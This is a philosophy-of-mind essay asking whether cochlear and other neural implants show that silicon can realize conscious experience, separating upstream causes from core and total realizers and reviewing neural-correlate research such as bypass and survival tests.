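# Replacing the causes of conscious states and replacing their neural realizers

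## From working implants to the claim that silicon can have experiences

A cochlear implant is an electronic device that gives a sense of hearing to people whose inner ear no longer works. A unit behind the ear picks up sound and converts it into electrical signals, which a transmitter passes to about two dozen electrodes inside the cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear. According to MIT Technology Review, the electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve, which carries the signal to the brain. The implant is a neuroprosthesis, a device that stimulates, records from or substitutes for part of the nervous system. The neuroscientist Koene (2006) traces the implant's history to Alessandro Volta, who put two metal rods in his ear, closed a 50-volt circuit and heard something like bubbling or boiling. William House fitted the first wearable implant in 1961, and by 2006 about 100,000 people had received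 one.

The writer Michael Chorost, who has an implant, told National Geographic that he could hear his interviewer "more than well enough to have a phone conversation", though he still considers himself a person with a hearing loss. When he hears a caller's voice, he has an experience in the philosophical sense, meaning that there is something it is like for him to hear it. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, calls this "the felt quality of your mental life" and gives the smell of morning coffee as an example.

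One could reason from Chorost's case that experience does not need nerve tissue, since electronics have replaced nerve tissue in his ear and he still experiences sound. One could then infer that if silicon can replace tissue in one person's hearing, a system built entirely from silicon could have experiences of its own.

If this reasoning worked, it would bear on a long dispute about substrate, the kind of physical material and mechanism that a state depends on. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the parties into biological theorists, who hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, and functionalists, who hold that the right causal organization is enough whatever the material. Mogensen writes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the strongest case for functionalism is arguably a thought experiment, but thinks it has important weaknesses. A device that already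 works in the heads of many thousands of people would therefore be a welcome substitute.

One reply is that the electronics replaced something that causes Chorost's hearing. His auditory nerve, brainstem and cortex remain, and the hearing itself may consist in what this native tissue does, meaning the person's own nervous tissue that still works after surgeons fit the device. On this view, the implant shows that electronics can cause an experience in a living brain, but leaves open whether anything else could have one.

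### Causing a state and making it up

The reply depends on the distinction between what causes a process and what the process consists in. A gas burner under a pan of water causes the water to boil. The boiling consists in bubbles of vapour forming throughout the water and breaking at the surface. If the cook moves the pan to an electric ring, the water still boils. This shows that something other than a flame can heat the pan, not that boiling can take place in electrical wiring. To find out whether boiling requires water, the cook has to replace the water with another liquid, such as alcohol, which also boils.

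An experience's realizer is what philosophers call the physical state that having the experience consists in. An upstream cause is an event or stage that helps bring about the realizer but isn't part of it. The informal inference from working implants to silicon experience works only if the cochlear implant replaced part of a realizer. The reply is that it replaced an upstream cause. Chorost's report of hearing a voice cannot settle which it replaced, because he would hear the voice either way.

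Volta's experiment is a useful check on intuition because it involved no implant or replacement. His battery caused him to hear bubbling, but it would be strange to say that the battery was part of his hearing.

Causing a conscious state and realizing it are easy to confuse, even for a writer who has the right vocabulary. In *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, Özkural (2018) says that a person's brain states "constitute" subjective experience, and he recognizes that these states need not include everything in the head. The mitochondria and DNA inside neurons are probably not included, just as a computer's power supply is not part of its computation. Such things are background conditions, which a system needs to work. Philosophers also distinguish a core realizer from the total realizer that contains it. Yet Özkural also cites eye implants and magnetic stimulation of the brain through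 the skull as confirmation that every mental state is identical to a physical state. These techniques show that experience changes when someone changes nerve activity, which a dualist who thinks that brain events merely cause experiences would also expect.

### The stages from ear and eye to cortex

How much the reply can explain depends on how much native tissue lies beyond the device. In hearing, the signal passes through these stages:

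1. The eardrum and the three small bones of the middle ear pass vibrations on to the cochlea.
2. Hair cells in the cochlea bend with the vibration and turn it into a signal for the nerve.
3. The auditory nerve carries the signal to the brainstem.
4. The cochlear nucleus, in the brainstem, receives it.
5. The superior olivary complex, also in the brainstem, compares the two ears, and the inferior colliculus in the midbrain gathers the results.
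6. The medial geniculate body, part of the thalamus, relays the signal to the cortex.
7. The auditory cortex, in the temporal lobe, processes it further.

The stages of vision are these:

1. The cornea and lens focus an image on the retina.
2. Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, turn light into a signal.
3. Bipolar cells pass it on, while horizontal and amacrine cells modify it.
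4. Ganglion cells collect the result, and their outgoing fibres form the optic nerve.
5. The lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the thalamus, receives most of these fibres.
6. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, receives the signal from the thalamus.
7. Later visual areas of the cortex process it further.

Both lists leave out the signals the brain sends back down these pathways and the fibres that take side routes, but their order is accurate enough to show where a device is in a pathway.

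The phrase "took over" in the informal inference is ambiguous. A device can bypass a stage by skipping it, drive a stage by imposing activity on it, or replace a stage by doing its work. A cochlear implant bypasses the eardrum and the bones of the middle ear. It replaces the hair cells as a transducer, a component that turns a physical stimulus into a signal the nervous system can use. It then drives the auditory nerve, and everything from stage 4 onward is native tissue.

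Hair cells are sensory receptor cells, not neurons, so strictly speaking the implant has not even taken over from nerve cells. The undated teaching page *Cochlear Implants* concludes that the implant proves the brain is plastic enough to learn to decode an artificial signal into speech, which fits the reply much better than the inference.

The eye is a less clear case than the ear. In *The Senses Have no Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1997) describes the retina as a part of the brain at the back of the eyeball, and anatomists also class it as part of the central nervous system. By his count, its roughly 100 million neurons feed an optic nerve of only a million fibres, each of which signals differences in light across a patch of the image or over time. Much visual processing therefore happens before the signal leaves the eye, so a retinal implant may replace brain tissue in a sense that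 a cochlear implant does not.

### Who has drawn the inference

Writers on the future of the mind often cite the cochlear implant as a first step towards replacing a brain, but the claims they base on it vary a good deal.

Some of them make claims about function but not experience. Koene orders the field from easiest to hardest. Neural prostheses come first, from cochlear implants to an experimental prosthesis for the hippocampus (a region central to memory). Next is whole brain emulation, which would reproduce the complete function of a brain on a different substrate. Last is mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer. Koene defines neuroprosthetics as the replacement of component functions of the central nervous system. Cochlear implants, his first example, do not quite fit this definition because they stimulate a nerve outside that system.

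The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts it more strongly in *The Singularity*: "We're also literally replacing sections of the brain." His examples are cochlear implants and implants for Parkinson's disease, but neither is a good one. The cochlear implant doesn't replace any section of the brain. Kurzweil says the Parkinson's implant replaces the cortical neurons that the disease destroys, but the cells whose loss produces the typical tremor and stiffness are mainly in the midbrain, and the implant stimulates tissue that has survived. Koene's description of it as a kind of brain pacemaker is much more accurate. Kurzweil concludes only that engineers can re-implement brain regions in electronics that perform the same functions. He says in the same piece that whether a machine is conscious is "not scientifically resolvable".

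His other writings follow this pattern. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil (2012) again cites the two devices as routine replacements of a very small part of the brain, then imagines a patient who has one procedure after another until no biological part remains. He draws a conclusion about personal identity, that the patient at the end is the same person. He also asserts, without argument, that a nonbiological copy of someone would be conscious, but that copy is a scanned duplicate, and he makes the claim before he discusses implants. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) expects people to come to accept conscious machines and describes this as "a political and psychological prediction" that science could not verify.

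Moravec says that experience would continue if electronics gradually replaced the brain. He moves from hearing aids to cochlear implants, then to electronic links for all the senses and muscles, and then to a brain in a vat that operates robot bodies at a distance. Since this brain will eventually fail, he asks why "neurological electronics like that which links it with the external world" should not replace the grey matter bit by bit. At the end, nothing of the original brain is left, and "our thoughts and awareness continue". This assumes that the replacement electronics can be "like" the links in the relevant way. But a link has to deliver input to the brain or collect its output, while a substitute for grey matter would have to do whatever grey matter does when somebody has an experience. The success of a link is poor evidence that electronics can do that. Moravec presents the passage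 as a forecast and gives no argument for moving from links to substitutes.

A book reviewed in The New York Review of Books contains a comparable leap. Its author wears two implants and calls himself "irreversibly computational", so the thought of having something like a BlackBerry in his head is not so strange to him. The reviewer replies that calling this an argument would be too generous. Even so, the author leaps only to the appeal of more hardware, and his remark implies nothing about where his hearing takes place.

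In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers argues that silicon could be conscious without relying on existing implants. He supposes that for every neuron there is an electronic element that perfectly duplicates its input and output, and argues that consciousness would most plausibly stay present throughout a gradual, neuron-by-neuron replacement. He acknowledges that no such computational duplicate is possible if some part of what neurons do is not computable. The cochlear implant does not test his premise, because its two dozen electrodes come nowhere near perfectly duplicating the thousands of hair cells they replace. *Can consciousness be simulated?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, considers a coarser replacement, in which implants restore the functions a patient loses to successive strokes, first in the visual cortex and later in the amygdala. The post holds that consciousness would survive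 this too, but adds that a thought experiment can only exercise intuitions.

Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partial replacements who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that these people are conscious. Already, few people seriously doubt that implant users are conscious, but that is because their brains are intact and nobody had grounds for doubt.

Schneider comes closest to treating real chips as evidence, and she states the condition that the informal inference omits. In her Chip Test, which Schneider (2016) sets in 2045, surgeons operate on a patient who is awake and put a microchip in place of a brain area responsible for one aspect of the patient's consciousness. She later says that if chips in such areas succeed, and people notice no deficits of consciousness, there is reason to believe that the chips' material could underwrite consciousness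 "when it's in the right architectural environment". This is a conditional claim about silicon inside a human brain. A cochlear implant would meet the condition only if someone had first shown that the hair cells are among the parts responsible for the experience of sound. She also warns against assuming that real chips will be functional duplicates of what they replace, since they may process information faster than the tissue did or be low-fidelity copies of it.

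None of these writers, in the works discussed, argues that a working implant already shows silicon realizing part of an experience. The closest published argument, in Sunday Grève and Yu's *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, concerns prosthetic limbs that exchange signals with the brain, so that wearers can control them finely and feel where they are. The argument has three premises. First, the human nervous system is constitutive of human consciousness. Second, people's conscious states normally include experience based in their limbs, because the nervous system extends into the limbs. Third, some amputees have experience based in a prosthetic limb, because engineers have artificially restored the relevant part of the system. Sunday Grève and Yu infer that the prosthetic limb is itself "partly constitutive" of its wearer's consciousness.

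They say it does not follow that a machine can be conscious, because some human part may be necessary and the limbs affect only the peripheral nervous system, outside the brain and spinal cord. But they find it hard to see why the location matters, since central and peripheral parts both consist, at some level of abstraction, of nerve activity. So they describe a future patient, Thesea, whose nervous system degenerates slowly and whose surgeons replace it piece by piece until she is a conscious machine. Until somebody discovers a point where the process must stop, they think the belief that it could succeed is reasonably justified.

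The problem starts earlier, with the first premise, which they gloss as the claim that nervous activity underpins everything that happens in a mind. This could be true even if the nerves of the arm only send signals to the brain regions that do the underpinning. Their own example gives some reason to think so. They mention that the new prostheses reduce phantom limb perception, which is an experience as of an arm or leg in somebody who has lost that limb, nerves included. So an experience of a limb can evidently occur with neither nerve tissue nor electronics where the limb would be. This does not refute them, since an ordinary experience of an arm might have a more extensive realizer than a phantom one. But they need a reason to believe that it does, and the prosthesis's success does not provide one. Applying the same argument to the cochlear implant would require a reason to believe that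 hair cells help realize auditory experience.

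## Core realizers, total realizers and background conditions

Whether hair cells help realize the experience of sound depends on what realization requires. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, traces the term to Hilary Putnam, who in 1960 distinguished the logical description of a Turing machine, an idealized computer, from the physical states that realize the states in the description. Machines built from different parts can fit the same description, so one logical state can have many physical realizers.

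Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, applied the idea to minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately simple example. In this example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the state to end. If the firing of C-fibres, a kind of thin nerve fibre, plays this role in humans, then this firing realizes pain in humans, and a human can be in pain simply by having C-fibres that fire.

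Sydney Shoemaker corrected that last step in *Some Varieties of Functionalism* (1981). As Wilson reports it, C-fibre firing is at best a partial realizer of pain. When someone is in pain, other parts of the nervous system are active too, and without them C-fibre firing could not play pain's role. If a surgeon cut a nerve and stimulated the C-fibres on the side that no longer reaches the spinal cord, the fibres would fire as they do in an injury, but the patient would not wince or want it to stop. C-fibre firing is therefore only the core realizer of pain, and the larger state that is enough for pain is the total realizer.

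Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, understands Shoemaker's total realizer to include the state of the person's entire mind at the time. This makes some sense if beliefs and desires help to define what pain is. But the total realizer of hearing a tone would then include everything else the listener believes and wants, which makes it of little use for working out what an implant has replaced. Wilson's version is more manageable.

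### Wilson's definitions and the case of blood pressure

Wilson starts with a property, H, and the system in which it is realized, S. He then defines two kinds of realization:

- A core realization of H is a state of whichever part of S people can most easily pick out as having a crucial causal role in "producing or sustaining" H.
- A total realization of H is a state of S that contains the core and is "metaphysically sufficient for H". In other words, S could not be in that state without H being present.

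He notes that the wording of the first definition is his own gloss and that Shoemaker may have meant something slightly different.

His example is a blood pressure of 120/80. Here S is the circulatory system, which consists of the heart, the blood and several kinds of vessel. The condition of the heart and arteries affects blood pressure most obviously, so the core realizer might be a strong heart together with clogged arteries. These don't guarantee 120/80 by themselves, because the pressure would fall if the person lost a lot of blood. The total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system that includes the condition of the heart and arteries and does guarantee 120/80.

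Wilson excludes from the total realizer any facts about the person that are unrelated to circulation, such as having brown hair. He also excludes background conditions, such as oxygen in the air, which the system needs in order to exist and work at all. So, strictly speaking, even a total realizer suffices for H only when the background conditions hold. He suggests a rough way to tell background conditions from the less prominent parts of the realizer. We expect a physiologist to improve our account of which states of the heart, vessels and blood make up a given blood pressure, but not to add much about the need for oxygen.

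Someone could try to shrink a realizer by counting most of it as background. Wilson replies that a single neuron could then totally realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green, given the right background each time, which he considers absurd. By the same reasoning, a single electrode in the cochlea could be the total realizer of a heard tone, with a living brain as its background. Wilson's defence against this is that biologists discover the boundaries of systems rather than choose them. That is plausible for digestion but less obvious for experience, where researchers still disagree about which parts of the brain are involved.

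The distinction matters because one device can be part of a realizer for one property and a background condition for another. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's heart with a mechanical pump. The pump becomes part of the core realizer of her blood pressure. She still has blood pressure, so a machine can evidently help to realize it. The pump also keeps her auditory cortex supplied with blood, and without it she would soon stop hearing. But it is only a background condition of her hearing, so we can't conclude from her case that metal and plastic can realize an experience of sound.

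### From realizers to neural correlates

Neuroscientists tend to talk about neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs) where philosophers talk about realizers. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, defines an NCC as a minimal neural system whose states are sufficient, under certain conditions, for corresponding states of consciousness. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, calls this the default definition in the field.

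Chalmers requires the neural system to be sufficient for the experience, rather than necessary, because two different systems might each be enough for pain, and then neither would be necessary. Fink adds that if some neural activity were by definition necessary for an experience, no silicon prosthesis could preserve that experience, whatever studies of patients showed. But sufficiency alone is too weak, since the state of the whole brain is sufficient for every experience the person is having. Chalmers therefore also requires the system to be minimal, so that no smaller part of it would be sufficient.

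The phrase "under certain conditions" is needed because an NCC may not be sufficient for experience in isolation. One candidate for an NCC of visual experience is the inferior temporal cortex, a region whose cells respond to particular objects and patterns. Chalmers says hardly anybody believes there would be an experience in the jar if someone cut this region out, put it in a jar and set it into the relevant state. An NCC that was sufficient in all circumstances would have to include a large amount of the brain. He calls such a system a total NCC, and the smaller system that neuroscientists usually look for a core NCC, adapting both terms from Shoemaker. The core has to be sufficient only in a brain that is working normally, though he allows for unusual sights and sounds and for limited electrical or magnetic stimulation. He excludes lesions and other changes to the brain's architecture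 because these could move an NCC elsewhere.

Conclusions drawn from Wilson may not carry over to Chalmers, because the two differ on what counts as background and on what "sufficient" means. Chalmers assigns everything in the total NCC apart from the core to "some sort of background conditions", so his background includes a good deal of brain activity that Wilson would count as part of the realizer. Wilson's total realizer is sufficient in the sense that it could not exist without the property it realizes, whereas Chalmers means sufficient given the laws of nature. Owen and Guta (2019), in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, likewise conclude that NCCs are best defined as physically sufficient. They want the definition to be neutral between physicalists and dualists, who can agree that an experience always accompanies a brain state but disagree about whether it consists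 in that state. Finding an NCC is therefore a step towards finding a realizer, but getting from one to the other also requires the claim that some kind of physicalism is true.

Fink notices another gap in Chalmers's definition of an NCC as a system. People have the system whether or not they are having the experience, much as a washing machine has a lingerie setting even if nobody uses it. But a realizer has to be a state the system is actually in.

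Replacing part of the cortex with a neuroprosthetic chip changes the brain's architecture, and Chalmers's definition does not require a core NCC to be sufficient under those conditions. The definition therefore does not imply either that the patient will have the experience or that they won't.

### Seeing something move

In *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, Block (2005) defines the core neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) as the part of the total NCC that "distinguishes one conscious state from another", and he calls the rest of the total NCC enabling conditions. So the core for seeing motion is whatever makes that experience different from seeing red or seeing a face. The best-developed example of a core is MT/V5, an area of visual cortex that Block connects with the experience of motion.

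Block cites several kinds of evidence linking MT/V5 to the experience of motion. The area is active when people see motion, when they look at a still photograph of a discus thrower in mid-throw, and when they have a motion after-effect, in which a stationary pattern seems to drift after they have watched a moving one. Magnetic pulses applied to the area through the skull disrupt the after-effect. Electrically stimulating cells there changes monkeys' judgements of which way a set of dots is moving. People with damage on both sides of the brain to a region that probably includes MT/V5 can lose all experience of motion, a condition called akinetopsia.

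We would also expect much of this if MT/V5 were just a stage on the way to the experience, since damage to both retinas also abolishes the experience of seeing motion. Magnetic pulses to MT/V5 are more informative because they can make people see moving phosphenes, which are brief flashes of light. So the retina isn't needed for at least simple experiences of motion, but the experience could still consist in something that happens after MT/V5.

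Block describes an experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh which suggests that activity in MT/V5 is not enough for an experience of motion, even in an otherwise normal brain. They applied pulses to MT/V5 and to V1, the primary visual cortex, so that the moving and stationary phosphenes overlapped. When the pulse to V1 came between 5 and 45 milliseconds after the pulse to MT/V5, all the subjects said that their phosphenes were mostly stationary. That delay is about as long as a signal takes to return from MT/V5 to V1. Block concludes that the core realizer is probably a loop of activity from MT/V5 to V1 and back, though he acknowledges that some data complicate this.

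Block agrees with Chalmers that the loop would not produce an experience of motion "all by itself in a bottle". Nobody knows exactly which other areas it needs. Block suggests asking what one could remove from a normal brain without removing the experience, and he thinks that the areas which make an experience available for reasoning and report might be dispensable. He cites an experiment in which Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal, parietal and superior temporal areas from one hemisphere of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the other. The monkeys stopped responding to what was in front of them. But if the emotional system in the damaged hemisphere was intact, they still moved their eyes and heads as if they were looking around, whereas monkeys without V1 just stare. This suggests that they may still have had visual experiences, but an animal can move its eyes without experiencing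 anything, so the size of the total NCC remains very uncertain.

The three accounts classify most of this the same way. For Wilson, activity in the loop is the core realizer, the other brain activity that must accompany it is the rest of the total realizer, and the blood supply is background. Chalmers's requirement of minimal sufficiency also singles out the loop, because after the pulse to V1 people seem to have activity in MT/V5 but no experience of motion.

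Block's definition is harder to apply to V1. V1 takes part in seeing colours and faces as well as movement, so it isn't clear that its contribution distinguishes one of these experiences from another. Block includes it in the core anyway. Perhaps the exchange of signals between V1 and MT/V5, rather than between V1 and some other area, distinguishes the experience of motion. The core would then be a pattern of interaction between the two areas. An engineer replacing the core would have to reproduce that interaction, so a substitute for MT/V5 that only sent signals forward would not be enough.

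### How causes get into the definitions

Wilson and Block both intend their definitions to describe part of what an experience consists in, but an upstream cause can satisfy the key phrase in each.

In Wilson's definition of the core, the problem is the phrase "producing or sustaining". A functionalist should say that C-fibre firing plays the causal role *of* pain, in that injury causes it and it causes wincing. Wilson says this too, but his definition describes a causal role *in producing* pain, and something that produces pain is a cause of it. His other test, how readily people identify the part as crucial, doesn't help because, as he says himself, it depends on what they know and what they are asking. For example, an audiologist whose patient has gone deaf from losing hair cells will readily identify hair cells as crucial to hearing.

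The C-fibre example, philosophers' favourite illustration of a realizer, suffers from this confusion, because C-fibres are quite possibly an upstream cause of pain rather than a realizer of it. Wilson takes pain to be realized by the nociceptive system, whose parts he lists as receptors in the skin, muscles and internal organs, the fibres that lead from them, neurons in the spinal cord, parts of the brainstem and thalamus, and an area of the cortex. The C-fibres are among the fibres near the start of this list, so they have roughly the position that the auditory nerve has in hearing. Owen and Guta call the example empirically inaccurate.

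Block's definition avoids the word "producing", but upstream causes also distinguish one experience from another. High and low tones bend hair cells at different places along the cochlea, and in a cochlear implant the choice of electrode helps determine how high a tone sounds. It doesn't follow that the experience consists partly in what the electrode does.

Wilson and Block could both reply that the core has to be part of something larger, which Wilson calls the total realizer and Block calls the total NCC. This is right, but it helps only if the larger thing excludes upstream causes, and neither definition ensures that. If brain activity is sufficient for an experience, so is the activity of the brain and ears together. Wilson requires only that the total realizer be a state of the relevant system, and his list for pain includes receptors in the skin. If the relevant system for hearing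 likewise includes the hair cells, then a cochlear implant replaces part of a total realizer, and the informal argument from implants succeeds by definition.

So the total realizer must meet two further requirements. First, it must contain nothing that could be left out while still leaving a sufficient state. This is Chalmers's minimality, applied to the total realizer as well as the core. (Many cells in a brain may carry the same content. Chalmers suggests treating duplicates that always vary together as a single system, which seems reasonable here too.) Second, the experience must consist in the state and not merely result from it. A stage that only brings about the rest of the state is a cause. Once the total realizer meets these requirements, Block's idea works well: the core realizer is the part of the total realizer that makes the experience this one rather than another.

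By this standard, hair cells are upstream causes if they contribute to hearing only by making the auditory nerve fire. V1 is harder to classify. The later pulse to V1 might abolish the experience of motion because it breaks a loop that constitutes the experience. It might equally do so because MT/V5 needs a signal back from V1 to sustain its own activity, in which case V1 would be a sustaining cause. The timing result fits both explanations, and separating them requires tests that hold one stage fixed while changing another.

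### Is the experience the core or the whole?

People who agree on which state is the core realizer and which is the total realizer can still disagree about which of the two is the experience.

Pober argues that mental states are core realizers. He quotes David Lewis, who reasoned in 1966 that an experience is defined by its causal role, so whatever physical state has that role must be the experience. Pober's example is a video display. Liquid-crystal screens and older cathode-ray tubes are different mechanisms, but he thinks they share a component that does the displaying, namely whatever illuminates the pixels. If we identify the display with that component, both machines contain the same kind of thing. Similarly, two creatures could share a mental state even if the systems around it differed.

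Wilson leans towards the total realizer. He says that being a realist about mental states means being a realist about at least their total realizations, and that identifying a core realization with a brain state does little to identify the mental state with one. The example of the tissue in the jar seems to support his view. If seeing motion were just the loop of activity between MT/V5 and V1, then that loop in a jar would be an experience of motion, and Block and Chalmers both reject that kind of result.

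Pober accepts that the brain's face-recognition area would recognize nothing if somebody took it out and ran the right currents through it. He replies that a state counts as a given mental state because of its place in a larger system. Similarly, a banknote would not be money without banks and shops, yet they aren't part of the note. This answer is coherent, so the jar example can't settle which of the two views is right.

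Suppose surgeons replace the loop between MT/V5 and V1 with a silicon device that does everything the loop did, they leave the rest of the brain alone, and the patient still experiences motion. If experiences are cores, her experience of motion is now a state of the device, and silicon has realized a whole experience. If experiences are total realizers, her experience is now partly silicon and partly living tissue. On either view, she is the one who sees. Wilson makes the corresponding point about ordinary brains, where lesions can occur in the visual system but the individual is the one who perceives.

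The two views differ more sharply about a device that replaces a non-core part of the total realizer. If experiences are total realizers, the device replaces part of an experience. If they are core realizers, it replaces only something the experience depends on, and it gives us no more evidence about whether silicon can realize experience than the mechanical heart does.

When a device replaces the core realizer, the choice between the two views makes less difference to the evidence than one might expect. On one view, the patient's experience is a state of the device, but it is an experience only because of the device's place in a living brain. On the other, her experience is a mixed state, and silicon now supplies the part that makes it an experience of motion. Neither view lets us infer from her case that a system with no living tissue would experience anything.

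One reason is that a core in Block's sense accounts for the difference between seeing motion and seeing red, but not for the difference between being conscious and being unconscious. Chalmers treats the neural basis of each difference as a separate question. He thought it plausible, on the evidence available in 2000, that the contents of experience depend on the cortex, while overall states such as being awake or dreaming depend on the thalamus or on its interactions with the cortex. If so, the device could supply everything that makes the patient's experience one of motion while her own thalamus still helped to make her conscious.

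## How to tell a cause of an experience from its realizer

Neuroscientists who look for the neural correlate of an experience often show people the same picture many times, so faintly or briefly that they see it on some trials and miss it on others. They then compare brain activity on the seen and unseen trials. Two groups independently objected that this comparison picks up too much. De Graaf, Hsieh and Sack (2012), in *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness*, divided the brain events that vary with an experience into prerequisites, substrates and consequences. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, drew the same division but called the middle item the NCC proper. Prerequisites help bring the experience about and consequences result from it, so only a substrate is a candidate for the realizer. "Substrate" here does not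 refer to the choice between silicon and nerve tissue.

Aru and colleagues illustrate a prerequisite with an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the head sometimes made people see a phosphene. The chance of seeing one differed by 15% between opposite phases of the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats about ten times a second. The relevant phase was the one before the pulse arrived, when there was no phosphene to experience.

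Melloni and colleagues tried to isolate the substrate by varying what comes before and after it. They asked people to rate how visible a target was in visual noise. A brain response at about 100 milliseconds distinguished seen from unseen targets only when people did not know what to expect. A response at about 300 milliseconds did so only when people had to store the target in memory. A response at about 200 milliseconds was most consistently linked to seeing. This narrows the search, but the 200-millisecond response could still be a prerequisite common to all the conditions.

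In *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, Polák and Marvan (2018) explain why a prerequisite can't also be the realizer. Causes and effects are distinct, so if a brain process causes a pain, the pain is something other than that process. A materialist then needs a second physical process that realizes the pain. They call the relation between successive brain events "horizontal" and the relation between an experience and its realizer "vertical".

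Timing can distinguish a cause from a realizer in some cases. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* points out that activity before an experience can cause it but can't underlie it. When a picture appears on a screen, the signal has to pass through the retina and several stations below the cortex before the viewer experiences the picture. But as Aru and colleagues observe, a prerequisite may stay active while the experience lasts. Hair cells keep responding for as long as a tone sounds, so timing alone can't show that they are only a cause. To show that, researchers need cases in which either the prerequisite activity or the experience occurs without the other.

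### The bypass test

In ordinary seeing, activity in the retina and the visual areas of the cortex varies with what the person sees, because these stages form a causal chain. Chalmers infers that only unusual cases can separate the realizer from the stages linked to it.

In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows each eye a different picture, and the person sees first one and then the other. Both retinas respond throughout, so a retina's response to a picture isn't enough for seeing it. Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to report which picture they saw, and found that activity in almost all the relevant cells in the inferior temporal cortex matched the report. However, some of the later stages of visual processing might still vary together whatever the eyes receive.

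Chalmers therefore also allows researchers to stimulate the brain directly. They test a stage by stimulating the one immediately after it. If the person has the experience while the earlier stage lacks the relevant activity, that earlier stage is probably not part of the NCC. For example, people see moving phosphenes after a magnetic pulse to MT/V5, even though no moving light has reached the retina.

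Signals sent back to earlier stages of the visual system can make the test unreliable. A pulse to MT/V5 can make a person see moving phosphenes, but it also sends activity back to V1, so the phosphenes do not show that a person can experience motion while V1 is inactive. The retina is an easier case because it receives very little input from the brain.

The experience that stimulation produces is also usually much poorer than the ordinary one. A phosphene is just a flash, so someone could suggest that the retina helps realize the detail in a normal view of a face. Chalmers also sets aside the possibility that there are two NCCs at different stages. If there were, the later one could be enough for the experience by itself, even though the earlier one also realizes it in normal life.

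A cochlear implant lets its user hear voices when the hair cells are dead, but it is not a decisive bypass test for those cells. The implant is still working while the user listens, so anyone who thinks that hair cells help realize auditory experience can reply that the electrodes have taken over that role. This reply is harder to make when a single magnetic pulse from a coil outside the head produces a visual experience, because the pulse does nothing resembling the retina's work. To answer the reply for hearing, it would help to find people who hear something when the ear is disconnected from the brain and no device has replaced it.

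### The survival test

In the survival test, researchers check whether patients who have lost a stage of sensory processing still have the relevant kind of experience in dreams, imagery or hallucinations. If they do, that kind of experience does not require the stage.

Tinnitus is a ringing or hissing that doesn't come from a sound outside the body. It is common in people with a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve that serves balance and hearing. When surgeons remove the tumour, they sometimes have to cut the cochlear (auditory) nerve. *Diagnostics and therapy of vestibular schwannomas* describes a survey of 242 patients, 171 of whom had tinnitus before surgery. Surgeons cut the nerve in 85 of those with tinnitus and preserved it in the other 86. Tinnitus after surgery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

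Cutting the nerve could have had a real effect even though the difference was not significant. But the tinnitus disappeared completely in only 25.5% of patients, about 44 of the 171. Even if the surgeons had cut the nerve in all 44, about 40 other patients with a cut nerve still had tinnitus, with no auditory nerve to carry a signal from that ear.

Results vary widely between hospitals. Tinnitus resolved in 12.4% of 129 patients in *Predictive factors of tinnitus after vestibular schwannoma surgery* and disappeared in 62% of 26 patients in *Cortical and subcortical gray matter changes in patients with chronic tinnitus*. Neither figure is broken down by whether patients kept the nerve.

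Some evidence suggests that cutting the nerve helps with tinnitus. *Quality of life in patients after vestibular schwannoma surgery* reports that 31 patients had tinnitus before the operation and 28 had it a year later. Only five had permanent relief, and surgeons had cut the nerve in four of them. *Does Attempt at Hearing Preservation Microsurgery of Vestibular Schwannoma Affect Postoperative Tinnitus?* found four new cases of tinnitus, all in patients whose surgeons had tried to save the nerve. These numbers are very small, but a damaged nerve may well help cause the ringing in some people. This is compatible with the result of the survival test, which depends only on some patients hearing ringing without the nerve.

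The main weakness of this evidence is that the tumour is usually on one side, so most of these patients have another ear that may still work. Activity in that ear might help realize the ringing. This seems unlikely when the patient hears the ringing on the side of the operation, but patients who had lost both nerves would be better evidence.

Similarly, people who lose much of their sight to eye disease sometimes see patterns, faces or small figures that they know are not there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Most of them have some working retina left, but doctors have also described such hallucinations in people who have lost both eyes. Many people who go blind as adults still have visual dreams.

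In cerebral achromatopsia, damage to areas on the underside of the visual cortex leaves a person seeing in shades of grey, although the colour-sensitive cells in their eyes still work. Some of these patients say they can no longer imagine colours or dream in colour, while others say they can. Since people can have visual experiences without eyes, losing colour experience with healthy eyes suggests that colour experience is realized in the brain rather than in the eye. It doesn't show that the damaged area was the realizer, since the area might only have supplied something that the realizer needs.

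Researchers can also use the survival test on stages that come after an experience. Aru and colleagues discuss neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that fire when a patient reports recognizing a picture and are completely silent when the patient doesn't. The firing appears to be a consequence of the experience, even though correlation alone would make these neurons excellent candidates for the realizer. Patients who have lost the region still perceive the world from moment to moment, but they lose the ability to form memories of it.

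They warn that a crude test can miss a real loss. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seem to see normally. But when experimenters show them a target and quickly cover it with another image, these patients need more favourable conditions to see the target. This deficit does not show that the prefrontal cortex is part of the realizer, because the region might just help to strengthen or maintain what people see.

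Chalmers raises the possibility that a lesion moves an NCC elsewhere, which is a more basic problem for the survival test. After surgeons cut the auditory nerve, for instance, the cortex could in principle take over a function it used to share with the nerve.

The bypass test is useful here because stimulation works at once. In *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, Miller (2014) notes that large reorganizations of the brain take days to weeks, which makes an instantaneous change of realizer very improbable. Each test therefore partly makes up for the other's limitation, since stimulation leaves the brain no time to reorganize, while tinnitus and hallucinations occur without stimulation.

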